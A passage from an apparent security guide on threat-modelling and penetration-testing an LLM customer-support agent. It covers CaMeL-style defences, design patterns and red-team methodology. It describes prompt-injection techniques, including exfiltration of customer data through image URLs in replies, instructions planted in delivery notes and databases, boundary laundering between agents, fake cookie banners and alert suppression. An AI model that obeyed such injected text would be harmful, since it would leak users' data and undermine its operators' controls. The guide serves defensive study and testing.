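The redesign limits the harm only if certain assumptions hold. The reviewer should write these down precisely enough that a tester would know what to try. "The agent handles customer data securely" is too vague, because no single observation would show that it is false.

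| Assumption | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| The code verifies the sender's identity | An email with a forged sender address makes the agent open the real customer's record |
| Code outside the model enforces every limit | A tool carries out a forbidden search, reply or refund when it receives the request directly |
| No other channel carries data out | Customer data appear in a request to an outside server or anywhere else an outsider can read |
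| Employees check refunds against the original email and order | An employee approves a refund that the order plainly does not justify |

Anyone can forge the sender's address on an ordinary email. To verify the sender, the retailer could check the digital signature that many mail providers add, or ask customers to log in before the agent opens their records. It also has to protect the registered address. If a caller can persuade the telephone support team to change that address, the caller will receive the agent's replies, so the agent's security also depends on the telephone procedure.

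The assumption about limits fails if the programmers merely instruct the model to search for the sender's record and leave it to fill in the customer number. This version can look the same as the safe one on a diagram, so the reviewer has to ask which component supplies the number.

Other outward channels are the hardest to rule out. Willison calls the ways a tool might leak data "almost limitless". Any web request can leak data, including one that loads an image or opens a link, because the web address can contain stolen text. Suppose an attacker forges an email from a customer, and verification doesn't catch it. The agent opens that customer's record and replies to the registered address, so the attacker doesn't receive the reply. But the forged email contains an injected instruction to include an image from the attacker's server, with the customer's home address in the image's web address.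 If the customer's mail program loads images automatically, it sends the home address to that server.

The retailer can close this channel by sending replies as plain text with links removed. It should then look for other channels, such as a log that an outside analytics company can read.

### Choosing a method

Reviewers who follow the seven steps still have to think of what could go wrong. Several established methods make this more systematic, and reviewers can combine them.

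**STRIDE** is Microsoft's set of six threat categories: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The reviewer considers each one for every component and data flow on the diagram. For the support agent, spoofing covers the forged sender, and tampering covers the injection stored in a delivery note. Repudiation means that someone denies an action and the records can't show whether they took it, as when a customer denies having asked for a refund. Denial of service might be a flood of long emails that runs up the bill for the model. Elevation of privilege occurs when a stranger gains use of the shared account through an email.

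STRIDE is quick to learn, and most security staff already know it. But a reviewer who examines components one at a time may find nothing wrong with the search tool or the email tool and miss the risk of combining them. OpenAI recommends starting with separate components because they are easier to analyse, but also recommends testing combinations of capabilities. Microsoft says failures in AI systems often occur where components meet rather than within a single component. After applying STRIDE to each component, the reviewer should still trace whole paths from untrusted text to a harmful effect.

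**Architectural risk analysis** is the broader process that McGraw described for conventional software. His institute, BIML, published a version for language models in January 2024. It lists 81 risks, adapted from 78 that BIML had identified for machine learning in general, and names ten as the most important. Twenty-three of the 81 lie inside the "black box", the part that the company training the model controls and its customers cannot inspect. McGraw told Farrow that the most important of the ten is a kind of feedback, in which models' mistakes spread online and end up in later models' training data.

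The retailer can do nothing about that, but it can turn the black-box risks into questions for its supplier, such as which data went into the model and how the supplier adjusted it afterwards. BIML offers its list only as a baseline and says that securing a system still requires examining that system's own design. The list is most useful to organisations that train or adapt models themselves.

**STPA-Sec** adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method, to deliberate attacks. The reviewers start with possible losses and identify the hazards, or dangerous states, that could lead to them. They then diagram who or what controls what, look for unsafe control actions that would create the hazards, and work out how an attacker could cause those actions. For the support agent, one hazard is that a customer's data is being sent to another person, and one unsafe control action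 is the harness sending a reply before verifying the sender. A control action can also be unsafe because it comes too late, as when an employee rejects a refund after the agent has paid it.

Because the analysis starts from losses, reviewers consider the whole system and cases where nothing has malfunctioned. Walsh and colleagues argue that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws, so one fix may prevent both. In their wargame, the defenders used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks on the drones. The attackers used a modified form of the method and knew the system only from outside. They proposed 21 attacks, 11 of which the defenders had not anticipated. Three attacks succeeded and seven partly succeeded.

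In one successful attack, the attackers exploited a useful feature of the drones, which automatically investigated anything ambiguous. The attackers created ambiguous signals to draw a drone away from the real threat, and the defenders had no countermeasure. Walsh and colleagues conclude that the method helps defenders anticipate attacks. It may well do so, but no team in the exercise used a different method for comparison. The exercise more clearly supports having a second group analyse the design from the attacker's side. STPA-Sec also takes more work than STRIDE, and the extra work is easier to justify for drones than for refunds.

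**Threat catalogues** list attacks that others have already thought of. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains one for AI systems called ATLAS. According to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, the catalogue groups attackers' techniques under 16 tactics, and published research or a documented incident supports every technique. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that the latest phase of one project added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and over 20 case studies. Users can filter the techniques by maturity to separate established threats from emerging ones. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly, so a review should name the release it used.

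OWASP, a non-profit community best known for its lists of web security risks, published a shorter catalogue for agents in December 2025. More than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners contributed to the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, according to OWASP (2025). Its ten risks, as Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the project, presents them, are:

- hijacking of the agent's goal
- misuse of legitimate tools
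- abuse of identity and privilege
- weaknesses in third-party components
- unexpected execution of code
- poisoning of memory and context
- insecure communication between agents
- failures that cascade from one agent to others
- exploitation of people's trust in the agent
- rogue agents

For the retailer, the first three entries describe the original flaw, and the entry on trust is a reason to worry about the refund approvals. The entries on communication between agents and cascading failures hardly apply, because the retailer has only one agent.

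Reviewers can use a catalogue to find attacks they had forgotten, but it won't cover risks specific to one retailer's refund rules. A team that starts with the catalogue may check ten headings without noticing that the search tool can open every record. It makes sense to do the worst-case analysis first and then use the catalogue to check for gaps. For an agent this simple, the seven steps, STRIDE at each trust boundary and a pass through OWASP's list are probably enough.

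### When to review, and with whom

The main review belongs before the build, when replacing the shared account means changing a diagram. A shorter one before launch checks that the programmers built what the diagram shows. AWS's *AGENTSEC09-BP01 Integrate AI-powered vulnerability scanning across the development lifecycle* recommends checking design documents before anyone writes code, each code change during development, and the deployed application, and warns against scanning only at deployment. The guidance promotes AWS's own scanning product, but the timing makes sense whichever tools an organisation uses.

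OpenAI calls for another review after launch when an agent gains new tools, data access, autonomy or execution environments that could change its impact. A supplier can also introduce such a change, for example by updating a read-only connector so that it can write data. OpenAI recommends keeping such new actions switched off until their owner has reviewed them. For the support agent, the retailer should also repeat the review when the agent starts receiving text from new sources, such as attachments or live chat, and whenever the $50 threshold is raised. Replacing the model changes less in the review, because the review already assumed that the model would obey the attacker.

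A design-time review needs people who know how each part of the system works in practice. The University of Illinois security team typically starts a review by talking to the lead and senior developers, according to its *Cybersecurity, Large Language Model (LLM) Code Review Discussion Questions*. For the support agent, that would be whoever wrote the harness. The review also needs the database administrator, who knows what the shared account can read, the mail administrator, who knows how easily a forged message gets through, and the support manager, who can say how carefully staff check refunds when they are busy. Someone from the business has to decide which losses are unacceptable, and a security reviewer from outside the project should lead the discussion.

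### How a poor review shows itself

The person who receives the report can often spot a weak review without repeating it. One bad sign is a diagram that shows a user, a model and a database but no accounts or permissions, because nobody can work out the worst case from it. Another is a list of threats copied from a catalogue, all rated "medium", with no mention of kettles, refunds or anything else specific to this retailer.

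The column of controls deserves the closest reading. If the control against a data leak is an instruction telling the model not to reveal other customers' data, the reviewers have relied on the component they were supposed to distrust. Help Net Security reports Rittenhouse and Johnson's rule that "the model is never the control." They consider it most important to refuse every tool call unless a policy outside the model permits it. A report that relies on employees' approval should explain what the employees will see and how many requests they will handle in a day.

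Reviewers who record no assumptions have almost certainly made some without noticing. A review that changed nothing is also suspicious, although a simple and cautious design may occasionally need no changes. The recipient can ask the reviewers how much the retailer would lose if the model did everything an attacker wanted for a whole weekend. Reviewers who have done step 5 can answer with a number of records and a sum of money.

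## What a design review can guarantee and what it misses

After the retailer's redesign, if the code correctly identifies the sender of each email and the search tool returns only that sender's record, the support agent can't open another customer's record, whatever the model does. No number of test emails could establish this. Design guarantees generally take the form "if controls A and B hold, outcome X can't happen."

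### Why the guarantee covers untried attacks

The model can reach the customer records only through the search tool, which the harness runs. That tool has no field for a name or customer number, so every call the model could output returns the same customer's record. The reviewer doesn't have to predict which call the model will output or which email would cause it, so the conclusion holds even for emails nobody has thought of yet, and it still holds if the model is replaced.

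A tester can check such a claim without fooling the model. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which proposes a way to secure systems in which agents delegate work to one another, reports an experiment with 609 pairings of a user's task and an attack. The researchers inserted the malicious tool call directly, as if the model had already obeyed the attacker. Because the security result depended mainly on enforcement outside the model, they used Claude Haiku 4.5 for this experiment and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to measure usefulness.

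The guarantee also helps investigators. If the agent does open someone else's record, A or B has failed, so they know to check those first.

An instruction telling the model not to look up other customers can't support such a guarantee, because nobody can check the model's response to every possible email. Extra training and injection detectors have the same weakness. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) classes all these measures as heuristic, meaning they make attacks harder but guarantee nothing. A detector built on a language model can itself be fooled, and attackers who adapt to detectors often get past them. The paper also points to computer vision, where more than a decade of research has not solved adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to mislead a model. Such safeguards can't serve as A or B.

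### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

The support agent's guarantee is easy to state because the agent has three tools and one job. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL (2025), short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, to give similar protection to agents that do many different jobs. It builds on Willison's idea of dividing the work between a model that can act and a model that reads untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

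1. A *privileged* model reads the user's request, but no untrusted text, and writes a plan in the form of a short program.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from an untrusted text, the interpreter passes that text to a *quarantined* model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as a date or an address.
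4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the labels and allows or refuses the call.

In one example from Nikolaou and colleagues, the program reads the messages in a chat channel, uses the quarantined model to find Bob's email address in them, and sends Bob a message about a meeting. An attacker who posts in the channel can't make the agent delete files, because the privileged model finished writing the program before anything read the post. But the attacker might get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The message would then go to the attacker, unless the policy blocks messages to addresses that came from untrusted text.

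Security engineers use the term "control-flow integrity" for the protection against added steps. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as having this property if its tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted text may still determine which branch of the plan the agent follows, but it can't add a branch.

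CaMeL doesn't fit the support agent neatly, because the customer's email is both the request and the untrusted text. The trusted request would have to be the retailer's standing instruction to handle each message under the returns policy. The program would then be much the same every time. It would use the quarantined model to classify the email as a request for a refund, a delivery update or something else, then fetch the order and follow the matching branch. A programmer could write that program once, so the agent wouldn't need the privileged model.

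Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, note that CaMeL has no proof that its interpreter always enforces its policies, and that its designers, Debenedetti and colleagues, called formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work. They also found that CaMeL can leak secrets. Suppose a program changes a variable only if an account balance is low. When the balance is high, the interpreter never marks the variable as secret, yet its unchanged value reveals that the balance is high. Another leak comes from the loop that retries a failed plan, which runs outside the code that tracks labels. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret one bit at a time.

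To rule out such leaks, Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents and proved its security properties in Lean, a program that checks proofs. Their theorem guarantees that the policy holds even if the model is completely compromised, as long as the model's plan does not explicitly reclassify untrusted data as trusted. The guarantee also requires the developer to label data sources correctly and keep the checks in place wherever data takes effect, such as at a payment.

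### What the benchmarks show

Many measurements of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 35 attacker goals in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel settings. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted it by dividing the tools among several agents, and ran 949 attacks against each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used CaMeL.

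The effect varied widely between models, which the average doesn't show. With GPT-4.1, CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 36.1% to 0.5%. With GPT-5.5, the rate was already 0% without CaMeL, so the test can't show that CaMeL makes that model more secure. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5 may still be vulnerable to stronger attacks than those in the benchmark. The argument from CaMeL's design applies equally to both models.

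Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two other models. With the label policies off, 5 of 622 completed attack runs succeeded, and the agents finished 67% and 71% of their tasks without an attack. With the policies on, none of 588 completed attack runs succeeded, but each agent finished only 37.5% of its tasks. Separating planning from reading stops most of these attacks even without the policies, because about two-thirds of them need a tool call that would never appear in the plan.

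In these figures, the policies stopped five attacks but reduced the agent's usefulness by almost half. The figures probably understate the policies' value, because the mix of attacks in a benchmark is arbitrary and a real attacker would concentrate on the ones that work.

Other estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task completion vary widely. *SecureClaw* (2026), a paper about a rival defence, reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but finished only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw finished 59. Researchers may not get the best performance from a competitor's software, and Garby and colleagues were also comparing CaMeL with their own system. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, say that CaMeL completed 67% of tasks in its original evaluation. The reduction seems to be smaller for stronger models. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of multi-step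 professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

Some of this loss comes from the tasks themselves. A few of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file that an outsider could have altered and to act on its contents, which the policies exist to prevent. A system can ask a person to approve such an action instead of refusing it. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), agents that tracked information flow needed 1.5 to 2.6 times fewer human interventions than an agent that didn't, and completed as many tasks. Fewer requests should leave employees more time to read each one.

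CaMeL's designers excluded some attacks from its threat model. Garby and colleagues report that one excluded case is a user asking the agent to pay the bill in a certain file after an attacker has replaced the file with a false bill. Attacks on their own agent succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs, both of this kind. The agent's plan had explicitly marked the file's contents as trusted, because otherwise it could not have done the task.

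Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, add that CaMeL trusts whatever the user types, including a malicious prompt that someone has tricked the user into pasting. They also point to side channels, which leak information without breaking any policy. For example, if a program reads a secret number and contacts an outside server that many times, anyone who can read the server's logs can learn the number.

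### Six design patterns

Many products don't need anything as general as CaMeL. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns for agents with narrower tasks. All six are based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What it blocks | What it costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Instructions hidden in the data that the tools return | Developers must foresee every request |
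| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Extra tool calls | An injection can still change the contents of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | One document influencing how the agent treats the others | A document can still get a wrong answer about itself, and many tasks can't be divided this way |
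| Dual LLM | A model with tools handles untrusted values only by reference, and a model without tools reads them | Untrusted text reaching the model that can act | The reading model may return false or malicious text |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program first, as in CaMeL | Steps that are not in the program | An injection can still alter the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Instructions in the message that would shape the reply | The reply can't use details that the system deleted |

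One of their case studies is a customer-service chatbot for a furniture retailer. Its designers could add a classifier that rejects questions that aren't about furniture, but because it accepts or rejects each message as a whole, it might let through an unrelated request added to a question about a sofa. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues then consider the action selector and context minimisation. To stop one customer from returning another's order, they suggest making customers log in or blocking the model's access to other people's data, much as the retailer did in its redesign.

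With an action selector, the support agent would match the email about the cracked kettle to "refund a damaged item" and send a standard reply. An email about a kettle with the wrong plug might match nothing on the list, and that customer would have to wait for an employee. The retailer has to decide whether the extra protection is worth those delays, given that its redesign already keeps other customers' records out of reach.

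### When agents work together or use a screen

Each agent in a system can satisfy a guarantee that the system as a whole does not. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents that all used CaMeL. An orchestrator received the user's requests, a database agent looked up information, and a notification agent sent emails and Slack messages. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, and the researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

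The database agent and the orchestrator both treated the planted text as data, as CaMeL requires. But the orchestrator included it in its request to the notification agent, which trusted the orchestrator as its user and sent the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that any hierarchy of two or more agents is vulnerable to it if some tool returns untrusted data and the agents can pass results on freely.

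Their repair gives each request separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter blocks tool output from the instruction channel. With the repair in place, no attack in the benchmark succeeded. On AssetOpsBench, it lowered task success by another 3.2 percentage points on average. The retailer has one agent, but it would face the same problem if it added a refund agent that took instructions from the support agent.

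Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because the effect of a click depends on what the screen shows at that moment. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the privileged model wrote a plan with branches for every situation it could foresee, such as a cookie banner covering the page. These agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

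The researchers then placed a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The agent's plan included clicking on cookie banners, so it clicked on the fake one and landed on the attacker's site without departing from the plan. In these attacks, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, the attacker chooses among actions the plan already permits. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code exposed only some of the fake banners. A second model that checked the first one's answers had trouble telling fake banners from real ones.

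CaMeL checks each tool call as it happens, so it has no natural way to express a rule about a whole job, such as "close every ticket that you open". Nikolaou and colleagues extend it by turning the plan into a diagram of all its possible paths and checking every path against the rules before the agent acts. If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model gets a description of that path and tries to repair the plan. For the support agent, the check could confirm that no path leads to a refund above $50 without an earlier approval. Because the check simplifies loops, it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

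### Where the guarantee stops

A review of a diagram can't establish that the programmers built what the diagram shows. Garby and colleagues found such a mismatch in CaMeL's interpreter, which treated text as trusted even after a program inserted an untrusted value into it. Someone has to read or test the code to find this kind of error.

A false assumption does even more damage, because the guarantee is still logically correct but protects nobody. The support agent's guarantee fails this way if attackers can forge a sender's address. Boundary laundering involves the same sort of mistake, since each agent in the experiment enforced its rules assuming that its user was trustworthy.

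Other harm can occur without any control failing. A customer who falsely reports a cracked kettle can get $35 back from an agent that works as designed. A permission check can limit the size of a refund, but it can't distinguish an honest claim from a dishonest one for the same amount. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a quarantined model used only to draft replies can still produce a draft that serves the attacker. An injection can also distort a summary, so the employee who approves refunds needs the original email.

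Reviewers also can't tell from a guarantee how often anyone will attack. If the retailer ships 40,000 orders a year, the limit of $50 per order on unapproved refunds allows losses of up to $2 million, though nobody expects to lose that much. The actual loss might be $5,000 or $100,000, and the retailer can't tell which from the diagram. It can lower the maximum by capping total automatic refunds at $1,000 a day, but to estimate the likely loss it needs other evidence, such as its records of false claims about broken goods.

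### How many threats reviewers miss

A guarantee also covers only the outcomes that the reviewers thought of. Researchers who study threat modelling measure how well reviewers identify threats by precision and recall. Precision is the share of reported threats that are real, and recall is the share of real threats that the reviewers reported. Recall is harder to measure because somebody has to know all the real threats. All but one of the experiments described here concern ordinary software.

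*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), a case study with partners in the car industry, compared a team using STRIDE with one using eSTRIDE, a variant meant to produce a shorter list. The STRIDE team reported 27 threats and the eSTRIDE team 13. Fifteen of the STRIDE team's threats were too vague to judge because they lacked an attack scenario or a vulnerability. Excluding these, the researchers found no incorrect threats in either list, so both teams had a precision of 100%. Counting the vague threats as errors would reduce the STRIDE team's precision to 12 out of 27, or 44%.

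The eSTRIDE team found eight high-priority threats. The STRIDE team's list was twice as long but included only four of those eight and no other high-priority threats, so it missed at least half of them. Only one team used each method, so the difference may come from the people rather than the method. Still, the result suggests that the length of a threat list is a poor measure of its quality.

Experiments have done little to settle which method reviewers should use. Reviewers can apply STRIDE to each component of a diagram or to each interaction between components. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022), teams of Master's students worked faster and more precisely when they went by interaction, whereas the original experiment had favoured going by component. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) notes that the difference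 in the replication was not statistically significant. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) mentions another replication that found two methods equally good, unlike the original experiment. A retailer can reasonably pick the method its staff already know.

In the drone wargame by Walsh and colleagues, the defenders failed to anticipate about half of the proposed attacks. This was a single exercise, but it gives little reason to think that reviewers miss fewer threats when a system contains AI.

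An organisation can estimate its reviewers' recall by having two of them work separately and comparing their lists. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way. If one reviewer finds n₁ real threats, the other finds n₂, and m appear on both lists, the total number of real threats is roughly n₁ × n₂ / m. Suppose the retailer's two reviewers find 12 and 10 threats, with 8 in common. The estimated total is 15, of which they have found 14. With only 4 in common, the estimate rises to 30, of which they have found 18. The formula assumes that all threats are equally easy to find. In practice, both reviewers tend to notice the obvious ones, so the true total is probably higher.

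Language models can draft a list of threats in minutes, but the figures for human reviewers don't apply to them. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* describes a planned experiment on a related question, whether diagrams and language models help people judge if a proposed threat is real. It is a registered report, so it sets out the method before there are any results. In the meantime, the retailer could give a model the diagram of an older system with known weaknesses, and count how many the model finds and how many it invents. The retailer should not use two runs of the same model as its two reviewers, because they are likely to overlook the same threats, which would make the estimate of missed threats too low.

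## How to penetration-test an AI system and what a finding proves

A penetration test can expose threats that reviewers missed and code that doesn't match the diagram, because the testers attack the running system. Suppose the retailer skipped the design review and built its support agent as first planned, with the shared service account and no restrictions on where the agent can send email. It then set up a test copy and hired two testers for two weeks.

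### What counts as penetration

In a conventional test, the testers usually prove they succeeded by showing something they shouldn't have access to, such as an administrator's password or a copy of a restricted file. An attack on the support agent may involve no break-in, because a tester can write to the public support address, as anyone can, and the agent issues an undeserved refund through an account it is allowed to use.

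Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, propose a definition that covers such cases. An attacker penetrates an AI system by making it behave in a way that violates an operational objective, which is an outcome or limit that the system should preserve even under attack. "No customer receives another customer's data" is one example. A result has to meet four conditions:

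- An explicit threat model states who the attacker is and what they can reach.
- That attacker has a feasible way to influence the model.
- The tester observes the behaviour that the attack caused, such as a tool call or a misleading summary.
- The behaviour violates a stated objective.

The definition of a penetration excludes an agent's own mistakes, such as misreading an order number and refunding the wrong item, because no attacker caused them. It also excludes attacks that cause the retailer no loss, such as persuading the agent to reply in verse, and attacks that start by altering the model itself, which require access that customers don't have.

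The main example in the paper is an assistant in a security operations centre, where analysts watch a company's systems for attacks. The assistant summarises alerts, looks up background information and recommends how urgently to treat each incident. It is meant to ensure that no serious incident is downgraded or closed without enough evidence and an analyst's confirmation. The attacker has no login and can't change the model, but can write text that the assistant will read while investigating, such as a web page or a file name. In that text, the attacker includes an instruction to treat related alerts as false alarms. If the assistant follows the instruction and a serious incident never reaches an analyst, the attacker has defeated the system's purpose without compromising any server or password.

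Allahbakhsh and colleagues would test for this by first giving the assistant a known serious alert without the planted text, to confirm that it escalates the incident correctly. They would then add the text and repeat the run many times. The example is hypothetical, so it has no success rates.

Under the older criterion, a tester succeeds by compromising a resource such as an account, a server or a database. The new definition also counts failures that leave every resource intact. It makes the most difference for systems that advise people, because an assistant can do harm by leaving something out of a summary. It makes less difference for a leak of customer records, which any tester would already report. The definition also depends heavily on how well the objectives are written. Allahbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that writing them well is difficult, partly because it requires judging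 what is acceptable.

### Testing the system and not just the model

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI red teaming should become a specialised part of cyber red teaming, the older practice of imitating attackers against computer systems. It cites a review of 69 papers on cyber red teams and 99 on AI red teams. None of the cyber papers described a team exploiting an AI component. All the AI papers did, but none reported scanning the surrounding system or exploiting ordinary software. Published papers may not reflect what working testers do, but a real attacker has no reason to stick to one kind of target and will take the easiest way in.

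Microsoft's red team had already drawn a similar lesson from more than 80 operations completed by October 2024, which Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) report on in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. In one, the testers used prompt injections in a less widely used language to discover the names of a product's internal functions. They then used an indirect injection to generate a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. Testing the model alone would not have revealed that the injections could expose this data.

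In another operation, the weakness was outside the model. An application that used AI to process videos contained an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool. An attacker could upload a specially made file that caused the application to send requests to internal systems that outsiders can't reach. The developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that simple handwritten attacks often worked as well as attacks computed from a model's internals, and sometimes better. Their lessons come from one company's selected cases and predate many current agents, but the surrounding system is more important now because agents have more tools.

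Some researchers would keep the two kinds of testing separate. They argue that AI is fundamentally different from other software, and that forcing cybersecurity practices on it could hold back a young field. This concern is reasonable for a company that trains models, because the text its models produce may itself be harmful. It is less persuasive for the retailer, whose possible losses all involve a database, a payment account or a mail server.

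### Agreeing the terms of the test

The retailer and the testers first agree in writing on the rules of engagement, which set out what the testers may attack and how. Sinha and colleagues recommend that the client define the scope and desired outcomes and give the testers reasonable legal protection, and that the testers stay within the limits and report what they find through agreed channels. The retailer should also check its model supplier's terms, since leading suppliers' usage policies often don't protect good-faith security research.

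A conventional scope lists servers and applications, but the scope for an AI system must also state which behaviour the testers may provoke. The retailer should decide whether they may plant text in customer records, place fake orders and trigger refunds. It can allow all three on the test copy if the customers are invented, the payment account holds no money and outgoing mail goes only to the testers' mailboxes. The copy needs the same code, model, settings and permissions as the planned production system, or a finding may not apply to that system. The retailer and the testers each need a contact who can stop the test at any hour.

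According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the threat model determines which tests are fair and how to judge their results. One of its examples is a company assistant that can read and send email and open private data. Attackers who know something about the assistant send it hidden instructions to pass the data on. For the retailer, the attacker might be an outsider who has several email addresses and one genuine customer account, can place orders, has no inside help, and wants money or other people's data. If the retailer's threat model leaves out dishonest warehouse staff, the report should say so.

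Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with the harm an attack could cause and working backwards to how an attacker could cause it. The testers then spend their two weeks looking for data leaks and improper refunds rather than trying to make the agent swear.

**What the testers know.** McGraw's objection to black-box testing applies here, because two testers with no inside information could spend most of the fortnight finding out which tools the agent has. The retailer can give them the architecture diagram, the list of permissions and the model's instructions, but require them to carry out each final attack with only an outsider's access. They can then plan efficiently, and the findings will still show what an outsider could do. An outsider would need longer to discover the same attack, so the report should state what the testers knew.

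**Success.** The two sides also agree beforehand what will count as a success, so that the testers don't count every strange reply.

| Objective | What counts as success | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' data stays private | A tester's mailbox receives part of another invented customer's record | The agent promises to send the record but doesn't |
| Refunds follow the returns policy | The payment system records a refund that the policy forbids | A tester lies about a broken kettle and the agent applies the policy correctly |
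| Strangers can't use the retailer's name | A third person's mailbox receives text that a tester chose | The agent repeats the text to the tester who wrote it |

All three successes leave evidence in a mailbox or a payment log, so nobody has to judge the agent's words. Automated testing often relies on such judgments, which may be unreliable. CSET examined 23 AI red-teaming resources, 18 of which could run tests directly. More than half of the testing tools used another AI model to score the results, but CSET found nothing in their documentation about how reliable the scores were.

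### Carrying out the attacks

The testers begin with ordinary weaknesses. They check whether the password for the service account appears in code or logs, whether the database accepts connections from the internet, and whether an outsider can call the tools directly without logging in. They also look for outdated components and unsafe default settings. A tester who finds the password can copy all 200,000 records from the live database without using the model, so testers who only send malicious emails could miss the fastest way to cause the largest loss.

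They then try injections through every source of text that reaches the model. These include an email's body, subject line, sender's name and attachments, as well as parts of the customer record, such as delivery notes. To test delivery notes, a tester saves an instruction as a note in their own customer account, then sends a harmless question about a parcel so that the agent opens the record. Testing only the email body would not show whether an injection through a delivery note works.

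For each source, the testers vary the kind of attack. An instruction may imitate the retailer's own instructions, appear to be part of a customer's complaint, be hidden from human readers, or be spread over several emails. The testers should also match the attack to the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that larger models are often better at reading encoded text, so encoded instructions that work on a large model may fail on a small one.

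Testers need to repeat each attack many times because a model can respond differently to the same email. Suppose they send one malicious email 50 times, resetting the system between attempts, and another customer's record reaches their mailbox six times. The observed attack success rate is 12%, but with only 50 attempts, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 24%. A tester who sent the email only once would most likely have seen nothing wrong.

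An attack that succeeds 12% of the time will probably work at least once if the attacker can repeat it enough times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 12%, someone who sends 20 emails has a 92% chance of getting at least one record.

Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari warn in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) that a success rate applies to a particular session and may not be reproducible, so they recommend a series of runs. They also note that attacks unrelated to an application's purpose can distort the rate. For example, a thousand general requests for forbidden content would reveal little about how the support agent handles refunds.

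The testers need to record enough for someone else to repeat the attack:

- the exact version of the model and its settings, including those that control how much its output varies
- the agent's instructions, tools and permissions
- the text the agent read, including anything from the customer record
- the number of attempts and successes
- the tool calls and their effects

Allahbakhsh and colleagues consider "the model was fooled" too vague for a report. In a useful finding, the tester would state that an outsider with no customer account sent an email that made the agent look up another customer's record and send it to an outside address, and that this worked in six of 50 attempts on a named version. The tester would also identify the objective this violates and suggest a repair.

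### What a finding proves

This finding proves that a stranger's email can extract another customer's data from the system the retailer built, and shows that nothing along the way reliably prevents the leak. A project manager can no longer answer a reviewer's warning by claiming that the mail filter or the model's training would stop such an attack, because a record has already reached the tester's mailbox.

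Some results prove less than others. Allahbakhsh and colleagues distinguish a confirmed penetration from a conditional one, which happens only under particular permissions or settings. If the leak depends on a setting that exists only in the test copy, the retailer has to check that production will never use it. The researchers also separate cases where an attacker influences the model but violates no objective, and errors that no attacker caused. In the remaining outcome, the testers observe no penetration under the stated threat model.

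A confirmed finding doesn't show how many other paths exist. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, asked ten professionals to test the same university network of about 8,000 computers and other devices, each for up to ten hours. Together they found 49 vulnerabilities, but the most productive individuals found only 13 each. Most participants found the same two, and most of the others were each found by only one or two people. The support agent is far smaller than a university network, so two testers should cover more of it, but the retailer still shouldn't assume that the paths in their report are the only ones.

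The finding also doesn't show how often attackers will use the path. If the success rate stayed at 12%, 100 malicious emails a year would cause about 12 leaks and 10,000 would cause about 1,200.

### Repairing the weakness and testing again

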